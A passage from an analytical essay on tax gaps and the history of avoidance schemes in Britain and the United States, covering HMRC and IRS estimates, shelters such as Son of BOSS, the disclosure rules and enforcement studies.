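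International profit-shifting is a larger omission. Tax Adviser, a British professional magazine, points out that the gap excludes profit-shifting that UK law cannot address without international cooperation. Before 2015, for example, Google used the "double Irish", a structure that sent profits through Irish companies to a place with little or no tax. The rules permitted this, so it added nothing to the British gap. *Is there a tax avoidance magic money tree?* (2024), by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, calls this a very valid criticism of the 2015 figures but a much weaker one today, because governments have since introduced many new anti-avoidance rules. It notes that even the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group whose methods the think tank has often attacked, puts Britain's current losses from multinational avoidance below £2 billion a year.

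HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 1% of the 2023–24 tax gap to avoidance and 12% to legal interpretation. Counting all of the legal interpretation share as avoidance and adding £2 billion for multinationals would give a total of around £8 billion. This is about 1% of all tax due, which is a lot of money but not enough to threaten the state.

The estimate leaves out advantages that Parliament knowingly allows, such as the ease of avoiding stamp duty on commercial property. Like percentage depletion and the American look-through exception, these are evidence about politics.

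### Revisions and hidden money

A tax authority can also count only the losses it finds or at least guesses at. If avoiders and evaders get better at hiding and inspectors don't improve, the measured gap will fall. The risk of missing losses is greatest offshore. Lacey complains that HMRC refuses to publish what it knows about the gap on British taxpayers' overseas income and gains. Tax Policy Associates found that HMRC doesn't systematically match reports of offshore accounts to people's tax returns, but thinks the sums HMRC misses this way are probably modest.

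Others think HMRC is missing far more. The campaigner and accountant Richard Murphy put the total gap at £90 billion in 2019, when HMRC's own estimate was around £35 billion. Tax Policy Associates rejects his figure, arguing that he didn't make the adjustments his method needs and that he could be right only if HMRC missed more than 95% of all evasion, despite auditing businesses at random. Random audits are a good answer to the objection that a tax authority finds only what it looks for. They work less well against a well-designed offshore structure, because an inspector can audit the right company and still not recognize what is missing.

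HMRC often finds part of the tax gap late. It put the 2023–24 gap at 5.3% in its 2025 edition and 6.0% a year later, and TaxWatch notes that revisions to past years are almost always upward. The most recent estimates therefore look better than they should. HMRC's estimate for 2022–23 has risen by 1.8 percentage points since it was first published. If the 2024–25 estimate rose by as much, it would reach 8.2%, and the long-term fall in the tax gap would become a rise.

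Another revision that large is unlikely, because HMRC's projections now include the higher losses among small companies, but the possible error is still larger than the trend.

### The American figures

The last official American estimate of the tax gap is for 2022. IRS (2024) projected that people and companies failed to pay $696 billion in tax on time, and that $606 billion would remain unpaid after late payments and enforcement. It expected to eventually collect 86.9% of the tax due, almost the same as the 87% for 2014–2016.

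The 2022 figure is weaker evidence of a stable share than it appears, because the IRS based it largely on audits of returns from 2014–2016 and assumed that people in each part of the tax system still behaved much as they had then. This came close to assuming steady compliance. The IRS attributed the larger gap to economic growth and changes in sources of income, with no change in behavior, but its method could hardly have detected a change in behavior. The IRS also lacked the data to fully cover corporate income tax, foreign income and digital assets, areas where a skilled adviser would be most useful.

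Newer figures might have helped, but the IRS has not released them. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the IRS listed its update for 2023, due in fall 2025, as delayed. The estimate was still missing in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The article reports the economist Paul Krugman's complaint that nobody can judge the effect of recent staff cuts without the estimate. Krugman said the agency had lost 40% of its information technology staff. This is an especially bad time to lack new figures, because data from a period of weakened oversight would help test whether rule-gaming is bounded or only delayed.

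The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimates in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that tax fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. Fraud requires willful misrepresentation, so the estimate covers evasion but not legal avoidance. The range is so wide that fraud could double from 2.5% to 5% of the tax owed and still fall within it.

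### Taxes that avoidance helped to end

All these series are also subject to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that are still around. A tax gap covers only taxes that exist. Suppose a state is owed £100 billion and fails to collect £7 billion. One of its taxes should raise £2 billion, but people avoid half of it, so the government repeals the tax. The state is now owed £98 billion and fails to collect £6 billion. Its tax gap has fallen from 7% to 6.1%, although it collects £1 billion less than before.

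Sweden's tax on share trading is the standard example. From 1984 the buyer and the seller of a share each paid 0.5% of its price, and in 1986 the government doubled the rate. The tax applied only to trades through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid it by using brokers in London. The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of the trading in the eleven most active Swedish share classes moved to London after the rate doubled. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991.

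Avoidance was probably a major cause of the repeal, but Sweden's financial deregulation at the time and the center-right government that took office in 1991 also contributed. The Swedish tax was also unusually easy to avoid. Britain has charged 0.5% on most purchases of shares since 1986, but its tax applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer and broker are, so investors can't avoid it by moving the trade to another city. They can still avoid it by using derivatives, much as Partnoy's bank did with its capital charge, yet the tax has survived. Sweden's experience is therefore better evidence against one badly designed tax than against taxing share trades in general.

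Taxes on net wealth, meaning everything a person owns minus debts, have fared worse. The OECD counted twelve member countries with such taxes in 1990 and only four in 2017: France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. France replaced its wealth tax with a tax on real estate alone in 2018.

It is tempting to count these as eight victories for tax avoiders. Wealthy people can move abroad, hide financial assets or shift money into whatever the law exempts, and governments did worry about this. They also worried about high administrative costs and low revenue, which are partly consequences of avoidance and partly not. The individual cases are quite different from one another:

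- Germany stopped collecting its wealth tax in 1997 after its constitutional court objected that the law valued real estate far more favorably than other assets. Outdated valuations were the immediate problem.
- The Netherlands replaced its wealth tax in 2001 with an income tax on an assumed return from people's assets. If the law assumes a 4% return and taxes it at 30%, the owner pays 1.2% of the assets each year, which is a wealth tax in all but name.
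- Sweden exempted the controlling owners of large listed companies in 1997, partly for fear that they would leave, and abolished the whole tax ten years later. Here the threat of avoidance did much of the work.

Repeal is also not always permanent. Spain suspended its wealth tax in 2008 and brought it back in 2011, when it needed the money. Avoidance therefore explains some of the decline from twelve to four, but the number of repeals doesn't show how much.

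A tax can also shrink without disappearing. Property taxes of all kinds raised 1.9% of GDP on average in 1965 and 1.7% in 2023, according to the OECD, although private wealth grew much faster than GDP in most rich countries during that time. Governments were collecting a smaller share of private wealth. Some chose to do so, and others had concluded that the richest owners would escape heavier taxes.

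### What the totals imply for the three claims

Totals give the closure claim almost no support, since a falling tax gap may mean that the authority won in court or that it lost. Schemes can also end because the tax is repealed. Trading in London stopped saving Swedish investors tax in 1991 only because Sweden had abolished the tax they were avoiding. A test of the closure claim should therefore count a scheme as closed only if the rule it defeated is still in force.

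The stable-share claim has better support. Britain's record over twenty years is reasonably good evidence for it when all kinds of noncompliance are counted together. The best evidence on skilled avoidance alone is indirect. Corporate tax revenue has risen, and even a generous estimate of Britain's current losses is around 1% of the tax due. Explosive growth in those losses would be hard to miss, but they could have doubled or halved since 2005 without anybody being able to tell from the totals.

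Total revenue figures are most reassuring about the risk of ruinous failure, because a modern state has many taxes. On average, OECD countries get about a quarter of their revenue from social security contributions, slightly less from personal income tax and a fifth from VAT. If companies avoided a third of all corporate tax, the average government would lose about 4% of its revenue. That would be painful, but the government could raise other taxes while it looked for a remedy. Sweden still collected taxes worth 50% of GDP in 2000, nine years after it gave up taxing share trades.

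The largest recent fall in the OECD revenue series followed the bank failures, and tax avoidance had little to do with it. Average tax revenue fell from 32.9% of GDP in 2007 to 31.5% in 2010, and took until about 2015 to recover.

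## Case histories of tax schemes in the United States and Britain

Histories of single schemes are patchier than national totals, but they give dates and sometimes costs. The United States and Britain eventually stopped most of the well-known schemes they went after, and each time promoters (the firms that design and sell schemes) found something else to sell. Whether this history shows rule-gaming to be bounded or only delayed depends on how large the replacements were.

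### American shelters for individuals

In the 1970s, doctors and lawyers bought paper losses that could save them more tax in the first year than they had paid in cash. Suppose a doctor put $10,000 into a partnership that bought a film. The partnership borrowed another $40,000 for his share, secured only on the film, so if the film failed, the lender could take it but couldn't make him repay the loan. The tax rules still treated him as having spent $50,000. If the partnership passed him a $25,000 deduction in the first year and his tax rate was 70%, he saved $17,500 in tax, which was $7,500 more than he had put in.

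Some of the tax came due later. Suppose he went on to deduct the full $50,000, saving $35,000 in tax, and then surrendered the film to the lender. The $40,000 debt he escaped counted as income, and at 70% he owed $28,000 on it. Including the $10,000 he had invested, he lost $3,000 overall, but he had had years of interest-free use of the government's money. Real estate could work out better, because the final gain could qualify as a capital gain, on which the top rate was 28% by 1979. He would then owe only $11,200 and finish $13,800 ahead.

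Nearly every major tax act from 1969 to 1986 included a provision against tax shelters, according to Yin (2001), in *Getting Serious about Corporate Tax Shelters*. The most promising early measure was the "at-risk" rule of 1976, which limited an investor's deductions to the money he stood to lose. Under this rule, the film investor could deduct only $10,000, which would save him $7,000 in tax and leave him $3,000 out of pocket in the first year.

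But the rule covered only a few kinds of investment, and it exempted real estate until 1986. *Abusive Tax Shelter History*, an IRS chronology, shows that Congress extended it in 1978 and again in 1981. Investors could avoid it by choosing a business it didn't yet cover, or by signing personally for a loan they never expected to repay. In 1981 Congress also made shelters more attractive by letting owners write off buildings over 15 years, much faster than before. It introduced penalties in 1982, and in 1984 it required promoters to register their shelters and keep lists of investors.

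Yin thinks the early measures failed because each targeted one technique, and taxpayers switched to a slightly more expensive one whenever that still saved them money. The abandoned measures stayed in the law and mostly caught people with bad advisers.

The passive-loss rule in the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was blunter. A person who takes no real part in running a business can generally use losses from it only against income from other such businesses, called passive income. He can carry unused losses forward until he has enough passive income or sells his stake. The rule applies regardless of how the business produced the loss or why he invested. Under it, the film investor's $25,000 deduction saves him no tax in the first year unless he has other passive income. The same rule would give Fleischer's busy doctor a reason to work on his alpaca farm, because he could then use its losses against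 his other income.

The figures Yin collected changed direction almost at once. The first two rows of the table cover individuals' investments in partnerships and S corporations, which are companies whose owners report the profits and losses on their own tax returns.

| Measure | Up to 1986 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Net losses reported | up 526% from 1975 | down 22% by 1997 |
| Net income reported | up 137% from 1975 | up 308% by 1997 |
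| Shelter returns under IRS examination | 182,731 in 1979, 426,634 in 1986 | 108,899 in 1989 |
| New shelter cases at IRS Appeals | 40,200 in 1986 | 4,824 in 1990 |

Yin checked whether reported losses had fallen because there were fewer shelters or only because investors could no longer use the losses. The test used the partnerships' own returns, which report losses whether or not investors can use them. Losses of limited partnerships, the most popular vehicle for shelters, rose by 123% between 1981 and 1986. Over the next ten years they barely changed, although income grew by more than 600%, so promoters had indeed stopped making so many shelters.

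The 1986 act also cut the top tax rate to 28%, which made every deduction less valuable, and lengthened the write-off periods for buildings. Some scholars think these changes would have ended the shelters even without the passive-loss rule. But the old shelters did not return after tax rates rose and the lower rate on capital gains came back, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the rule worked.

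This closure was about as complete as any in tax history, and it came 17 years after the act of 1969 and ten years after the at-risk rule. It also did harm, because the passive-loss rule applied to existing investments and the loss of tax benefits helped push down the price of buildings that savings and loan associations had lent against.

### Shelters for large companies

The passive-loss rule didn't apply to most corporations, and promoters turned to them. The consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive had made a large taxable gain by selling a subsidiary, and in 1989 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold it a way to produce a matching loss. Chirelstein and Zelenak, in *A Note on Tax Shelters*, give a simplified version with rounded numbers:

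1. Colgate puts $33 million into a partnership, Merrill puts in $2 million and a Dutch bank puts in $140 million.
2. The partnership buys $175 million of notes. It immediately sells them for $140 million in cash plus new notes worth about $35 million, whose payments depend on future interest rates.
3. Because the total price is uncertain, the tax rules spread the $175 million cost evenly over six years, at about $29 million a year. The partnership therefore reports a first-year gain of $111 million. Most of it belongs to the Dutch bank, which pays no US tax.
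4. The Dutch bank takes its money back and leaves. The next year the partnership sells the new notes for $35 million, deducts the remaining $146 million of cost and reports a loss of $111 million. Nearly all of this loss belongs to Colgate.

After subtracting its $20 million share of the first-year gain, Colgate had a loss of about $90 million on paper, but it had really lost only the fees. An appeals court rejected the deduction by two votes to one in 1998, nine years after the partnership began. When the Treasury wrote the six-year spreading rule to replace an older method that let sellers put off their tax, it fixed one weakness but created another.

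By the late 1990s the government was finding new shelters every year. The Treasury Department's white paper *The Problem of Corporate Tax Shelters* (1999) counted nearly 30 narrow legal fixes in the previous few years. Some came quickly, such as the one for "fast-pay" stock, which supposedly let companies deduct the repayment of a loan as well as the interest. The Treasury learned of the scheme early in 1997, and the authorities stopped it with a notice and proposed regulations. By then one investment bank had reportedly created nearly $8 billion of these investments in a few months.

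Other schemes took much longer to close. Companies insured their employees' lives, borrowed against the policies and deducted the interest, while the policies' value grew untaxed. The 1986 act limited the deduction to interest on $50,000 of loans per insured person, so companies insured more people. The supermarket chain Winn-Dixie took out policies on about 36,000 employees in 1993. Congress ended most of this practice in 1996 and 1997, and its estimators expected the change to raise more than $18 billion over ten years. The Treasury expected closing another scheme, which involved real estate trusts, to save $34 billion over ten years.

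Together these two schemes would have cost about $5.2 billion a year, or nearly 3% of federal corporate tax receipts in 1999. These estimates are forecasts of the losses that the new laws prevented. Neither scheme had yet cost close to its ten-year total.

When the authorities acted against one scheme, promoters could replace it almost immediately. In a "lease-in, lease-out" deal, an American bank might lease a German city's sewers and lease them back to the city, which gave the bank tax deductions and the city a fee. The IRS ruled against these deals in 1999. Promoters then replaced the first lease with what they called a sale, and the deals continued until Congress acted against the new version in 2004.

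High costs didn't prevent these schemes. In one case the white paper describes, the company's transaction costs were $24.8 million, about 26.5% of the tax it hoped to save. Fleischer is right that such costs eliminate many plans, but a shelter can be worthwhile even at a very high fee when the alternative is to pay all the tax.

### Was the corporate tax base eroding?

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which advised most of the 500 largest American companies, told Congress that there was no systemic problem. In *Prepared Testimony of Kenneth J. Kies* (1999), Kies pointed out that corporate tax payments had grown from $100.3 billion in 1992 to $184.7 billion in 1999, almost twice as fast as the economy. He also attacked the only figure in circulation, the law professor Joseph Bankman's estimate that shelters cost $10 billion a year. Bankman had admitted that it was "obviously just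 an estimate".

Kies had an obvious interest in the answer. He had also been chief of staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation when it helped close the life insurance scheme. The Treasury's white paper quotes the committee's chief of staff at the time, who saw a potential for "substantial erosion of the corporate tax base" if Congress had done nothing.

But Kies's revenue figures were real. They rule out a collapse, though they are weaker evidence against a loss of $10 billion a year. He put corporate profits at $603 billion in 1999, so such a loss would lower the effective tax rate by only 1.7 percentage points. By his own figures, the rate rose by 1.5 points between 1998 and 1999 alone, from 31.2% to 32.7%. Companies could have been costing the government $10 billion a year without the loss being recognizable in his data.

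Even if Bankman's figure was right, corporate shelters cost only about half a percent of all federal revenue. They certainly had fewer users than the individual shelters, since the IRS was examining more than 400,000 individual shelter returns in 1986. It is unclear whether they also cost less, because each corporate deal was far larger and nobody had measured the cost of either wave well enough to compare them.

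### Son of BOSS

Promoters also went back to rich individuals, with schemes that the passive-loss rule didn't cover. The best known was Son of BOSS, named after an earlier shelter that the IRS had attacked in December 1999. In a simplified version, a taxpayer bought an option for $10 million and sold a nearly identical one for $9.9 million, leaving only $100,000 at stake. He then put both into a partnership. He counted the $10 million he had paid as the cost of his share in the partnership, but ignored what he might owe on the option he had sold, on the theory that an uncertain obligation wasn't a debt. When he left the partnership with about $100,000, he claimed a loss of $9.9 million.

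The IRS put Son of BOSS on its list of abusive transactions in August 2000, but at first only corporations had to disclose such transactions on their tax returns. The IRS extended the requirement to individuals and partnerships in June 2002, and clarified what counted as "substantially similar" to a listed scheme because taxpayers were reading those words very narrowly.

Enforcement became much tougher after that. In 2004 the IRS offered Son of BOSS users a settlement that required them to give up all the claimed losses and, in most cases, pay a penalty. By March 2005 it had collected more than $3 billion from over a thousand taxpayers. The accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing in 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million. Its shelters had generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion. Deutsche Bank paid about $550 million in 2010 for its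 part in tax shelters.

The government still lost some cases. A judge dismissed charges against 13 former KPMG employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the IRS had only three years, instead of six, to challenge certain returns that overstated what the taxpayer had paid for an asset, so some users of Son of BOSS escaped because the IRS had not challenged their returns in time.

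### Courts, penalties and the economic substance law

Much of the fight over tax schemes was about what a taxpayer risked by trying one. If losing only means paying the tax he owed anyway, with interest, he may as well try. Chirelstein and Zelenak describe how promoters dealt with the added risk of penalties by supplying a law firm's opinion. It typically ran to forty or fifty pages and concluded that the scheme was "more likely than not" to succeed. The client could then show that he had relied on respectable advice.

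Congress tightened the disclosure requirements in 2004 and added larger penalties. A company that hid a listed shelter now owed $200,000 per transaction, and a promoter could lose half its income from the shelter. Chirelstein and Zelenak thought these measures would fail, because penalties for losing in court can't deter people if courts keep upholding the shelters. They cited five government defeats in 2001 and 2004.

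Compaq, the computer maker, won one of those cases. It had bought shares in a Dutch company and sold them back within about an hour, which entitled it to a dividend and a credit for the Dutch tax on that dividend. In Yin's simplified figures, Compaq lost $1.5 million before US tax and gained $1 million after it. Congress had already closed the scheme for later years when the appeals court approved it in 2001, so the government's defeat did little damage to future revenue. Until 2012, traders in Germany used a related but cruder scheme, known as cum-ex, to reclaim dividend tax that nobody had paid.

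In 2006, appeals courts also overturned each of the three defeats of 2004, at least in part. But a taxpayer deciding whether to buy a shelter in 2004 couldn't have known that would happen, and that uncertainty was part of what promoters were selling.

American judges had long used an *economic substance doctrine* to reject deals that changed nothing except the tax bill. They applied it inconsistently, and one court in 2004 doubted whether it was constitutional. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A taxpayer who fails the test faces a penalty of 20%, or 40% if they didn't disclose the relevant facts, and can't use a lawyer's opinion as a defense.

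The IRS then hardly used the doctrine. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that a directive of July 2011 made agents work through more than two dozen factors before they could ask a senior executive for permission. Three sentences of the directive came word for word from a 66-page letter by tax lawyers who wanted restrictions. One of those lawyers wrote that the doctrine would now resemble Santa Claus, "more talked about than seen". An IRS agent told ICIJ that he gave up on using the law after one attempt.

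The IRS dropped many of the restrictions in 2022. In October 2023, it won a major case under the law over a $2.4 billion deduction claimed by the telecommunications company Liberty Global, which appealed. When government inspectors asked how often examiners had considered using the doctrine, the IRS couldn't give them a number.

The IRS defends its handling of the law, and the inspectors found no preferential treatment of multinationals. Courts also kept applying the older, judge-made doctrine to deals from before 2010, so the doctrine was used more than the statute. Still, Congress argued about a general rule for ten years and then got very little enforcement of it for the next twelve. This case is mixed on the test of whether the people with the power to close a scheme wanted to, because Congress wanted the law used and senior IRS officials were more cautious.

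### Easements and small insurers

The shelters marketed in the 2010s mostly abused tax reliefs that Congress had created on purpose. A landowner who permanently gives up the right to build on his land, by granting a *conservation easement*, can deduct the value he has lost as if he had given it to charity. Promoters turned this deduction into an investment. Suppose a partnership buys farmland for $1 million, and an appraiser inflates its value to $10 million by treating it as the site of a resort. The partnership promises never to build the resort and claims a deduction of $9 million. If the investors paid $2 million in all, including fees, and their tax rate is 37%, they save $3.3 million in tax.

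The IRS listed these deals as abusive in December 2016, but the deductions still grew from roughly $6 billion for 2016 to about $9 billion for 2018. In December 2022, Congress generally denied the deduction if it exceeds 2.5 times what the partners have invested. At a 37% tax rate, the largest permitted deduction saves 92.5 cents for each dollar invested, so the deal no longer pays on tax alone. Like the passive-loss rule, this limit works without anyone having to prove a motive, or even that the appraisal was false. Two leading promoters received prison sentences of 25 and 23 years in January 2024.

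*Micro-captive insurance* has lasted longer. A business owner sets up a small insurance company, and the business pays it premiums, often to cover unlikely risks. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer can choose to pay no tax on them if they stay below an annual limit, now well over $2 million. Congress created the modern version of this tax relief in the same 1986 act that ended the old shelters. A couple who owned jewelry stores in Arizona used such an insurer to increase their annual insurance deductions from about $150,000 to more than $1 million. The insurer paid no claims until the IRS began an audit, and the Tax Court ruled against the couple in 2017.

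In 2022, courts struck down the IRS's 2016 notices on easements and micro-captives because the agency had issued them without first asking for public comments, as it was required to do. The IRS had to start again with formal regulations, which it completed for easements in October 2024 and for micro-captives in January 2025.

Easement deductions of $9 billion cost perhaps $3.3 billion in tax. That is a third of Bankman's estimate for corporate shelters in 1999, when the economy was less than half as large. Micro-captives add to the loss, but the marketed shelters of the 2010s still look smaller than those of the 1990s. However, companies may have replaced their shelters with ways of shifting profits abroad, which by most estimates cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Promoters don't sell these arrangements like packaged shelters, and many of the arrangements predate the crackdown. Measuring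 how much profit shifting replaced shelters requires statistical studies of the companies.

The IRS is now weaker than when it won most of these fights. In 2022 Congress gave it about $80 billion in extra funding over ten years, but has since taken back at least half. By the spring of 2025 the IRS had lost nearly a third of the agents who audit complicated returns, and it began 2026 with roughly a quarter fewer employees than a year earlier. In April 2025 it announced plans to withdraw reporting rules for a partnership scheme, three months after completing them. Kies became the Treasury's top tax policy official the same year.

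Although the IRS has lost auditors, the courts have become stricter. In November 2025 the Tax Court applied the 2010 economic substance law to a micro-captive and upheld penalties under it. If promoters respond to the loss of auditors, the evidence will take years to appear, because the IRS often discovers a shelter long after customers have filed their returns.

### Britain makes promoters disclose

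Britain put more effort into shortening the lag. Before 2004, the tax authorities usually found out about a scheme from tax returns, months after the end of the tax year in which people first used it. Since then, promoters have had to tell HMRC about many kinds of new scheme under the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns.

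*Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, found that promoters had disclosed 2,289 schemes by the spring of 2012. The government had made 93 changes to tax law since 2004 to counter avoidance. It could act quickly. On 5 March 2012 HMRC, the tax authority, learned of a scheme that used property businesses to create artificial losses. Eight days later ministers announced a change in the law, which applied from that day.

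That stopped new sales, but it didn't settle the tax bills of people who had already bought the scheme. HMRC had to investigate them separately, and it had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies. One investigation began in 2005 with an anonymous tip about a partnership scheme. HMRC chose a lead case in 2006, spent years gathering facts and was still preparing for court in 2012. The oldest open cases dated from the early 1990s.

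The lag in the model of yearly losses therefore has two parts in practice. A government can close a scheme to new customers in a week but take ten years to collect from existing ones. Customers keep the disputed money in the meantime and pay interest if they lose, which amounts to a loan from the tax authority on terms many people would accept. Promoters' fees often included a contribution to the cost of defending the scheme in court.

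HMRC won 51 of 60 judgments between April 2010 and the audit, but these wins had little effect on sales of schemes. The number of tax returns disclosing partnership loss schemes rose from 337 to 2,169 over several years in which HMRC was already challenging such schemes. Promoters also risked little by failing to disclose their schemes, because HMRC had obtained only 11 penalties since 2004, each of £5,000.

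The audit also covers one of the few cases in which the size of the replacement schemes can be estimated. Partnership loss schemes had 14,000 users and put £3.5 billion of tax at risk. When the government legislated against them in March 2007, promoters developed schemes based on tax relief for interest, which had 900 users and put £1.1 billion at risk, about five times as much per user. HMRC's estimates of tax at risk include sums that may turn out not to be owed, but they suggest that the new schemes fell far short of replacing the old ones.

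### Making users pay first

Britain added two stronger powers soon after the audit. The first was the general anti-abuse rule of 2013, which lets HMRC cancel the tax advantage from an abusive arrangement even if the arrangement complies with every specific rule. An arrangement counts as abusive if it can't reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. This double test protects taxpayers where sensible people could disagree. An independent panel gives its opinion on cases before HMRC applies the rule. The panel took four years to publish its first opinion, in 2017, which is a long time, though the rule may have deterred schemes that nobody recorded, as may the American law of 2010.

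The second measure, the *accelerated payment notice*, was cruder and probably had more effect. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to send these notices to many users of disclosed schemes, requiring them to pay the disputed tax up front and refunding it if they win. The notices brought in billions of pounds within a few years and removed the main advantage of a slow dispute. Schemes are hard to sell when users must pay the tax immediately, even if HMRC takes just as long to reach court.

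The notices also gave promoters a new reason not to disclose their schemes, because disclosure is one of the triggers for a notice and so exposes clients to an immediate bill. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) acknowledges that disclosures have declined and proposes to make non-disclosure a crime. The government once reported a 95% fall in disclosures as a success. Part of that fall must reflect fewer schemes, since large firms had left the market, but some of the remaining promoters were clearly hiding theirs.

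HMRC's estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have fallen a great deal. The last column below covers income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax. In its later estimates, HMRC attributes these losses to marketed schemes, but the 2010–11 figure covers all avoidance of those taxes.

| Tax year | All avoidance | Income tax, National Insurance and capital gains tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | £5 billion | £2.1 billion |
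| 2018–19 | £1.7 billion | £0.6 billion |
| 2020–21 | £1.2 billion | £0.4 billion |
| 2023–24 | £0.7 billion | £0.2 billion |

The first figure comes from the audit report of 2012, the second from HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)*, the third from HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022) and the last from HMRC's 2025 tax gap figures. They don't form a consistent series, because HMRC changed its assumptions about the causes of the gap in 2023 and its method for estimating avoidance in 2025. In March 2025 it still estimated the loss from marketed schemes at around £0.5 billion, but three months later its new estimate was £0.2 billion.

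The loss from marketed schemes probably did fall all the same. In its March 2025 consultation, HMRC put the loss at £1.5 billion in 2005–06, so it had fallen by two-thirds before the last change of method, even though prices and incomes rose over that period. Tax practitioners told the auditors that large accountancy firms were already less active by 2012. This is the best example in either country of successor schemes being smaller than those they replaced.

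### What remained was disguised pay

The number of individuals using schemes is less encouraging. According to HMRC's records, it rose from 26,000 in 2014–15 to 44,000 in 2017–18, then fell to 31,000 in 2020–21. The later consultation puts it at about 36,000 for 2022–23. The number of employers using schemes did fall, from 4,000 in 2014–15 to 1,000 in 2020–21.

According to the magazine Taxation, there were in effect two marketed schemes in 2013, one based on artificial losses and the other on disguised pay. The loss schemes failed in court, and some of the people who ran them faced criminal charges. By 2020–21 disguised pay made up about 99% of the remaining market.

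A worker in a disguised pay scheme typically gets a small taxed wage and a larger payment that the promoter calls a loan, which nobody expects him to repay. Parliament legislated against abusive employee trusts in 2003 and against disguised pay more broadly in 2011. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for HMRC in a case involving Rangers football club. The legal question was largely settled by then, but people were still buying the schemes more than five years after the ruling.

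The partnership schemes of the 2000s served people with large incomes to shelter, whereas the typical user of the schemes operating in 2020–21 was an agency worker or contractor. Hospital work was the most common employment among users, though HMRC recorded each person's best-paid job, which may not have been the job paid through the scheme. HMRC estimated that 70 to 80 *umbrella companies*, which employ temporary workers on behalf of other businesses, were operating the schemes. Many closed within two or three years, and new ones replaced them.

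These promoters profit even if the scheme fails, because they collect fees while it runs and the worker gets the tax bill later. When a tribunal fined a company called Hyrax £1 million, HMRC noted that Hyrax had run a successor to K2, a scheme that made headlines in the early 2010s. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) reports that participants had paid an estimated £38 million in fees, but that Hyrax had no current assets and HMRC was unlikely to collect even the fine. Skilled avoidance had turned into something closer to fraud on the users, and stronger legal arguments do little to stop that.

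Punishing users has had mixed results. In 2017, Parliament passed the loan charge, a new tax on outstanding loans from past schemes. The government launched a review of it in January 2025 to help "bring the matter to a close", according to HM Treasury's *Loan Charge Review 2025 Government Response* (2025). TaxWatch published another article titled *Use of disguised remuneration avoidance schemes more than doubled after Loan Charge*. The charge clearly didn't end the market, but it may have had little to do with the jump in HMRC's user figures for 2017–18, which HMRC thinks came mainly from better detection.

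HMRC has also acted against the promoters who sell the schemes. By the end of 2024 it had named 129 promoters and imposed more than £41 million in penalties on promoters who ignored orders to stop. The auditors reported 50 to 100 active promoters in 2012, and HMRC now counts 20 to 30. That number has hardly changed in recent years, however, which suggests that new promoters replace the ones who leave.

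Britain's remaining schemes therefore cost less than their predecessors, but they involve at least as many individuals as a decade ago, and the tax is harder to collect. The most promising response is to make someone who can't easily disappear responsible for deducting it. Under a change announced in 2024, responsibility for the tax on umbrella workers' wages was due to move in April 2026 to the recruitment agency, or to the business using the worker if there is no agency. An agency that might have to pay the missing tax itself has a good reason to check whether workers are receiving part of their wages as loans.

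## Studies of what happened after enforcement changed

A case history can't show what would have happened without the crackdown. Sales of a shelter may fall because Congress banned it, or because share prices fell and clients had fewer gains to hide. Researchers can separate the two only if they have a comparison group, such as taxpayers or accounts that the new rule didn't affect. A few studies of tax enforcement have such a group, and the best of them is a true experiment.

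### An audit experiment in Denmark

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent randomly chosen people letters threatening an audit. Because people were assigned at random, the groups otherwise differed only by chance.

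In *third-party reporting*, someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, tells the tax authority how much the taxpayer earned. The main result is that people failed to declare about 0.3% of the income reported this way, compared with about 42% of the income that only they reported, such as profits from self-employment.

Overall evasion was still only a little over 2%, because third parties reported about 95% of all income:

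0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 42% ≈ 2.4%

If third parties had reported only half of all income, the same two rates would imply that people hid about 21% of it. Denmark's high compliance therefore owes a lot to third-party reporting. Differences in honesty between employees and the self-employed don't explain it well, since people with a lot of self-reported income also declared nearly everything that third parties reported about them.

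Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year. They did not change how much people declared of the income reported by third parties, which was already declared almost in full.

Like HMRC's random audits, the experiment was poorly suited to finding money in secret foreign accounts. It also provides little evidence about legal avoidance. Kleven and colleagues found that higher tax rates increased evasion slightly, but the effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behavior.

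### Treaties that moved the money

Foreign accounts were a gap in third-party reporting, because a Danish bank reported its customers' interest income to the tax authority but a Swiss bank didn't. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties promising to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

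When France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information, one of France's richest people had about $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. Her wealth manager was later secretly recorded suggesting that she move the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had made no such agreement with France.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested whether other people did the same. It used confidential figures on how much the residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. The paper could therefore compare French deposits in Switzerland before and after the treaty with deposits between pairs of countries that had no treaty.

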